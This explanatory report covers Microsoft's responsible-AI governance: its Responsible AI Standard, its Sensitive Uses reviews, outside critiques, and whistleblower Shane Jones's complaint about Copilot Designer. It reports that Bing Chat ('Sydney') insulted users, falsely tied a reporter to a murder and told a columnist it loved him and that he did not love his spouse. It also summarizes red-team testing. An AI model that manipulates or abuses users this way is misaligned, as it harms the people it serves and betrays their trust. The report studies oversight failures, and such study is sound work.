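Tay would have had trouble meeting several of these requirements, particularly those on demeaning content and failures. The Standard also requires teams to assess a system's impact routinely, so it relies less than the Sensitive Uses review on somebody noticing that a project is dangerous.

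Microsoft added requirements for generative AI in 2023 and has since rebuilt the Standard, with contributions from more than 80 employees. According to Microsoft, the new version has separate chapters for AI that the company develops and for other companies' AI applications that it deploys. Some requirements apply to every model, platform or application, while others apply only in particular situations, such as when an AI agent can take actions for a user. Microsoft says this structure lets it update the rules more quickly.

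### The program in 2026

In its latest transparency report, published on 1 September 2026, Microsoft reported that the Sensitive Uses team had handled more than 1,900 submissions since 2019. Over 450 of them, nearly a quarter, came between July 2025 and June 2026. More than 30% of those recent cases involved AI agents or similar systems, and nearly 30% were custom projects for customers. Microsoft also counted nearly 2,500 reviews of generative AI products and features over the same 12 months.

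One of the sensitive cases was Copilot Cowork, an agent that can send emails and arrange meetings for a user. Its developers made it ask for approval before sending or changing anything, unless the user had already given permission. They also made it refuse requests to evaluate individual employees' performance.

The totals show how much work the reviewers do, but not how strict they are. Microsoft doesn't say how many projects the reviewers refused, restricted or approved without changes, or how many people work in the Office of Responsible AI.

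A Responsible AI Council heads the program, led by Brad Smith and Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer. It meets every quarter and brings together vice presidents from all areas of the business. Below the council, division leads and champs put the policies into practice. The program's leaders also report to a committee of Microsoft's board.

Aether's current role is less clear. In 2025 Microsoft listed it among the teams that help identify and manage AI risks, but left it out of its 2026 description of the program. The omission does not show that the committee has closed. Aether may have become less important, or Microsoft may have described the program differently.

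It is also unclear whether either body helped to write the Humanist AI Code of Conduct, Microsoft's draft rules for how its own AI models should behave. Microsoft AI, the division that develops those models, opened a public consultation on the draft in September 2026 with *Humanist AI in practice*. THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026) reported that the draft puts human control ahead of capability and finishing a task, and that Microsoft had not yet used it in training. The transparency report, from the same month, does not mention the code, but it includes Microsoft AI's models among the products that teams assess under the Responsible AI Standard. The Office of Responsible AI's rules therefore apply to those models regardless of who wrote the code.

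## How have outside observers judged their influence?

Outside observers have generally praised the design of Microsoft's responsible-AI program but doubted its power over products. The praise comes mainly from a study of the company's processes. Journalists and academics who saw products fail have raised the doubts, as have employees who spoke to reporters or regulators. Nobody outside Microsoft appears to have measured how often the Aether committee or the Office of Responsible AI changed a decision.

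### Early verdicts

*Responsible Use of Technology* (2021), a case study by the World Economic Forum and the Markkula Center, gives the most favorable assessment. It was the first in a series meant to help other organizations put ethics into practice, so it looked for methods worth copying and did not audit Microsoft.

According to the World Economic Forum's summary, the researchers considered Microsoft's culture, its tools and processes, and how well these worked. They praised exercises that help teams imagine what could go wrong, including a role-playing game called Judgment Call. They also liked that one group of employees agreed on personal responsible-AI goals with their managers as part of performance reviews.

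The summary has weaker evidence of results. It cites features of a few products, such as the emphasis on transparency in Custom Neural Voice, and says that without Microsoft's commitments these products "might have been designed in a less responsible way", which is a guess. The researchers also compared Microsoft with a list of best practices that the Markkula Center published in 2018, and found that the company had adopted or begun to adopt most of them. This is good evidence that Microsoft was doing what ethicists recommended, but not that the recommendations worked. The summary doesn't specify which staff or records the researchers had access to, and it describes no case in which reviewers and a product team disagreed.

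ITPro had been less impressed in April 2020. It called Aether a non-binding advisory body that promoted "fairly vague principles" and could neither create nor enforce policy. It also said that most of Microsoft's AI policies were still in a pilot phase. Its main source, Natasha Crampton, head of the Office of Responsible AI, did not dispute that Aether's role was advisory. She described her office as the "governance complement" to Aether and expected to extend the Responsible AI Standard to the whole company by the end of the 2021 financial year.

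ITPro was right about Aether's formal powers. But advice can influence decisions without being binding, and ITPro could not see how often leaders followed Aether's advice.

The same question came up in a case study of Aether by the researcher Jessica Cussins Newman. Wright (2020) summarized the study for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute in *Research summary*. Newman welcomed the "Ask Aether" line, which let any employee raise concerns. But people had questioned the committee's influence after Microsoft won a $10 billion contract in 2019 to rebuild the US Defense Department's cloud computing. Microsoft replied that its principles allowed military work as long as the systems were safe, reliable and accountable. Aether published no objection, though it apparently raised a policy concern at an executive retreat that year. Wright concluded that the committee's impact was "still to be seen".

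### Bing Chat

Bing Chat, the chatbot Microsoft added to its search engine in February 2023, was a much more public test, and the company was confident about it. In an interview released three days after the launch, Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, called Tay one of the "catalyzing events" behind Microsoft's work on AI safety. Mollman (2023), in *Microsoft is upstaging Google in A.I. now*, quotes him as saying that staff resisted OpenAI's new technology less than one might imagine, because they knew how to prepare it for launch.

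Within days, the chatbot was insulting the people testing it. It compared an Associated Press reporter to Hitler, Pol Pot and Stalin and claimed to have evidence tying the reporter to a murder, according to NBC DFW's *Bing's AI Chatbot Has Insulted People's Looks and Compared Them to Hitler*. It told New York Times columnist Kevin Roose that its name was Sydney, that it loved him and that he did not really love his spouse.

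Microsoft had put Bing Chat through its responsible-AI process. In Microsoft's *Meeting the AI moment* (2023), published days before the launch, Brad Smith wrote that a team had begun studying OpenAI's technology in the summer of 2022 to see how it behaved without extra safeguards. He gave stereotypes and convincing falsehoods as examples of the risks the team found, but didn't mention hostility toward users.

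Microsoft's *The new Bing* (2023) describes how the company tested the Bing chatbot before release. Red teams attacked it over numerous rounds, while other testers looked for faults without trying to break it. Microsoft also built a system in which one AI program played the user in simulated conversations and GPT-4 checked the results for harmful content. Microsoft says the Office of Responsible AI and Aether both took part in the work, but their advice remains private.

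Critics judged Microsoft's safeguards by how Bing Chat behaved. "Has this been well vetted? Clearly not," the AI researcher Gary Marcus said in The Day's *Microsoft's AI chatbot might love you or hate you*. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, told the Associated Press it was "utterly bizarre" that Microsoft had removed the guardrails OpenAI had put on ChatGPT. This was a guess. Bing Chat ran on GPT-4, a newer model than the one ChatGPT was using at the time, so there may have been no such guardrails to remove. In WHYY's *Microsoft’s new AI chatbot has been saying some ‘crazy and unhinged things’* (2023), he also said this was not a responsible way to release a product that would interact with so many people, a broader complaint that does not depend on his guess.

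Microsoft's executives answered that the problems were rare and that only real users could have revealed them. Yusuf Mehdi, a corporate vice president, told NPR that there were "literally a handful of examples" among a million testers. Scott told Roose that such problems would be "impossible to discover in the lab". Crampton said in a statement reported by Fortune (2023) that companies could introduce cutting-edge technology safely "with the right guardrails". Microsoft limited the length of conversations because it had found that the chatbot's tone went wrong in sessions of 15 or more questions, although the Associated Press had provoked it with only a few questions.

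In November 2022, more than two months before the new Bing launched, a user in India complained on Microsoft's support forum that a chatbot called Sydney had told her "you are irrelevant and doomed". Mollman (2023), in *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’*, could not confirm that the replies were authentic, but Microsoft acknowledged that Sydney was a forerunner of the new Bing. According to Matsakis (2023), in *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft’s rogue chatbot ‘Sydney’*, the customer service representative who replied had no idea what the complaint was about. Mikhail Parakhin, the executive in charge of Microsoft's web services, said there had been "literally zero negative feedback of this type", then admitted that his team had missed some cases.

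This badly weakens Scott's defense. He may have been right that a laboratory could not reveal the behavior, but Microsoft's field test did, and the complaint seems not to have reached anyone who could act on it. In *What did they know, and when did they know it?*, Marcus placed the complaint in a timeline from Tay through the Responsible AI Standard to Bing, and found it hard to believe that a company with that history had gone ahead. Matsakis faulted Microsoft for not initially disclosing the test in India, since she considered disclosure the bare minimum under its own transparency principle. Microsoft told her that the tests had informed its work on the new Bing and that "past learnings" had helped shape its AI principles.

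OpenAI may also have warned Microsoft directly. The Siasat Daily's *OpenAI warned Microsoft to go slow on integrating its AI into Bing* relays a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had advised Microsoft to move slowly because reducing the strange and inaccurate replies might take time. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* summarizes an April 2026 New Yorker investigation, which reported that Microsoft tested GPT-4 through Bing in India in 2022 without clearance from a safety board it ran jointly with OpenAI. Microsoft at first denied using GPT-4 in those tests and later confirmed it, but the confirmation did not cover the claim about the board. Microsoft has said that it also runs its own safety review of each product before release. If OpenAI did give such warnings, a lack of foresight does not fully explain Microsoft's difficulty. Neither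 article reports what Aether or the Office of Responsible AI thought.

Many people compared Bing Chat with Tay, but the comparison is only partly fair. Tay posted its abuse in public, where anyone could join in. Microsoft opened Bing Chat to people on a waiting list who had signed in to an account, which let it restrict the chatbot without taking it offline. It had also held back an earlier OpenAI model for more than a year because the model was too inaccurate for search, according to Jordi Ribas, the executive in charge of Bing. Microsoft was more careful in 2023 than in 2016, but it still missed behavior that reporters brought out within about a week.

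### The ethics and society team

In March 2023, a month after Bing Chat's launch, Microsoft laid off its ethics and society team. Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams* first reported the layoffs. The team was separate from Aether and the Office of Responsible AI, which both remained in place. While the office wrote company-wide rules, this team worked with designers inside the AI division to apply them. A former member said that people would look at the office's principles and say, "I don't know how this applies". The team had also created Judgment Call, the game the World Economic Forum had praised two years earlier.

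The team peaked in 2020 at about 30 engineers, designers and philosophers. Microsoft cut it to about seven in October 2022. Platformer obtained a recording of the meeting that followed, in which John Montgomery, a corporate vice president, said pressure from Scott and Satya Nadella to get OpenAI's models to customers quickly was "very very high". When an employee asked him to reconsider, he declined and said the work would move into the product teams.

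This recording is some of the best evidence about the program's position inside Microsoft, because it captures what a manager privately told staff. It is also awkward for the company's account of its governance, since Scott now co-chairs the Responsible AI Council. But it concerns a reorganization and doesn't show leaders overruling the Office of Responsible AI on a product.

Platformer came closer to that when it reported on a memo the team wrote in 2022 about Bing Image Creator, which generates pictures from text. The team warned that the tool could imitate living artists so well that its images were almost impossible to tell from the originals. It proposed blocking artists' names from prompts. Employees said Microsoft released the tool in test countries without doing this. Microsoft said it had changed the tool before launch to address the team's concerns. Both accounts could be true if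 Microsoft made a milder change than the one the team proposed.

In *Microsoft’s A.I. ethics layoffs send a worrying signal*, Meyer (2023) wrote that Microsoft must have asked itself whether a company can focus too much on AI ethics. Microsoft replied that over six years it had increased the number of people working on responsible AI in its product teams and in the Office of Responsible AI. The reply is reasonable but incomplete, because specialists inside a product team report to the managers whose deadlines they might delay. Microsoft later wrote in *7 takeaways from a year of building generative AI responsibly* that centralizing the review of new releases made it easier to find and fix vulnerabilities.

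### Shane Jones's complaint

The most detailed criticism of the Office of Responsible AI came from Shane Jones, a software engineering lead at Microsoft. On his own initiative, he spent three months testing Copilot Designer, an image generator built on OpenAI's DALL-E 3. He found that it added sexualized images of women to harmless requests. For example, the prompt "car accident" once produced a woman in underwear kneeling in front of a car. OpenAI had disclosed a similar tendency in October 2023, so Microsoft could have known about the problem without his tests.

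In March 2024 Jones took his concerns to the Federal Trade Commission and to a committee of Microsoft's board. In his letter to the board, Jones (2024), *Microsoft Governance and Responsible AI Concerns*, he wrote that reports to the Office of Responsible AI went to an email address that forwarded them to five employees, and that people who sent reports got no tracking number or promised response time. He added that a senior leader for Copilot Designer had told him the office did not pass on reports about the product. He called the process "confusing, inconsistent, and immature" and contrasted it with Microsoft's well-developed system for reporting security flaws.

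Jones had asked Microsoft to withdraw Copilot Designer until it was safer. When the company refused, he suggested warnings and a "mature" rating for its Android app, which Microsoft had rated suitable for everyone. An internal post about the problem drew more than 70,000 views.

Microsoft told the Associated Press that it appreciated the whistleblower's testing and had recommended its own "robust internal reporting channels" (O'Brien, 2024, *Microsoft whistleblower sounds alarm on offensive, harmful imagery*). This did not address his complaint that he had used those channels and found them inadequate. The Federal Trade Commission confirmed only that it had received his letter.

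Jones could see only part of the system, and his claim about unforwarded reports is secondhand. Still, he described much the same weakness that the complaint from India had exposed in 2022. Microsoft had put most of its visible effort into checking products before release, and reports of problems found afterward could apparently lead to no action.

### Hidden successes and visible failures

Microsoft keeps most of its review cases confidential, which skews all of these judgments. The public usually never hears about a harmful project that reviewers stopped, but anyone who uses a harmful product that got through can post a screenshot. People who judge the program by its scandals will therefore tend to underrate it, and those who rely on Microsoft's hand-picked examples will tend to overrate it.

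Independent testing could correct for both, but Microsoft has kept control over what it shares. In voluntary commitments, Microsoft (2023) promised that experts independent of the product team would test high-risk systems before release. Those experts could still work for Microsoft, and the company promised to share summaries with key stakeholders only "as appropriate". In *AI Chatbots Need the Guardrails Social Media Never Got*, Luca Belli (2026), who co-founded Twitter's machine-learning ethics team, recalls a similar weakness at social media companies. They began giving outside researchers access to internal data around 2017, but could withdraw it at any time because no law required it.

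Outsiders don't know whether Microsoft's reviewers had seen Bing Chat's hostile replies before February 2023, or whether any of them asked for a delay. If they never saw the replies, the testing was inadequate. If they saw them and objected, they lacked the power to stop a launch that the company's leaders wanted. If they knew about the replies and decided that a limited preview was an acceptable way to learn more, their judgment was at fault.
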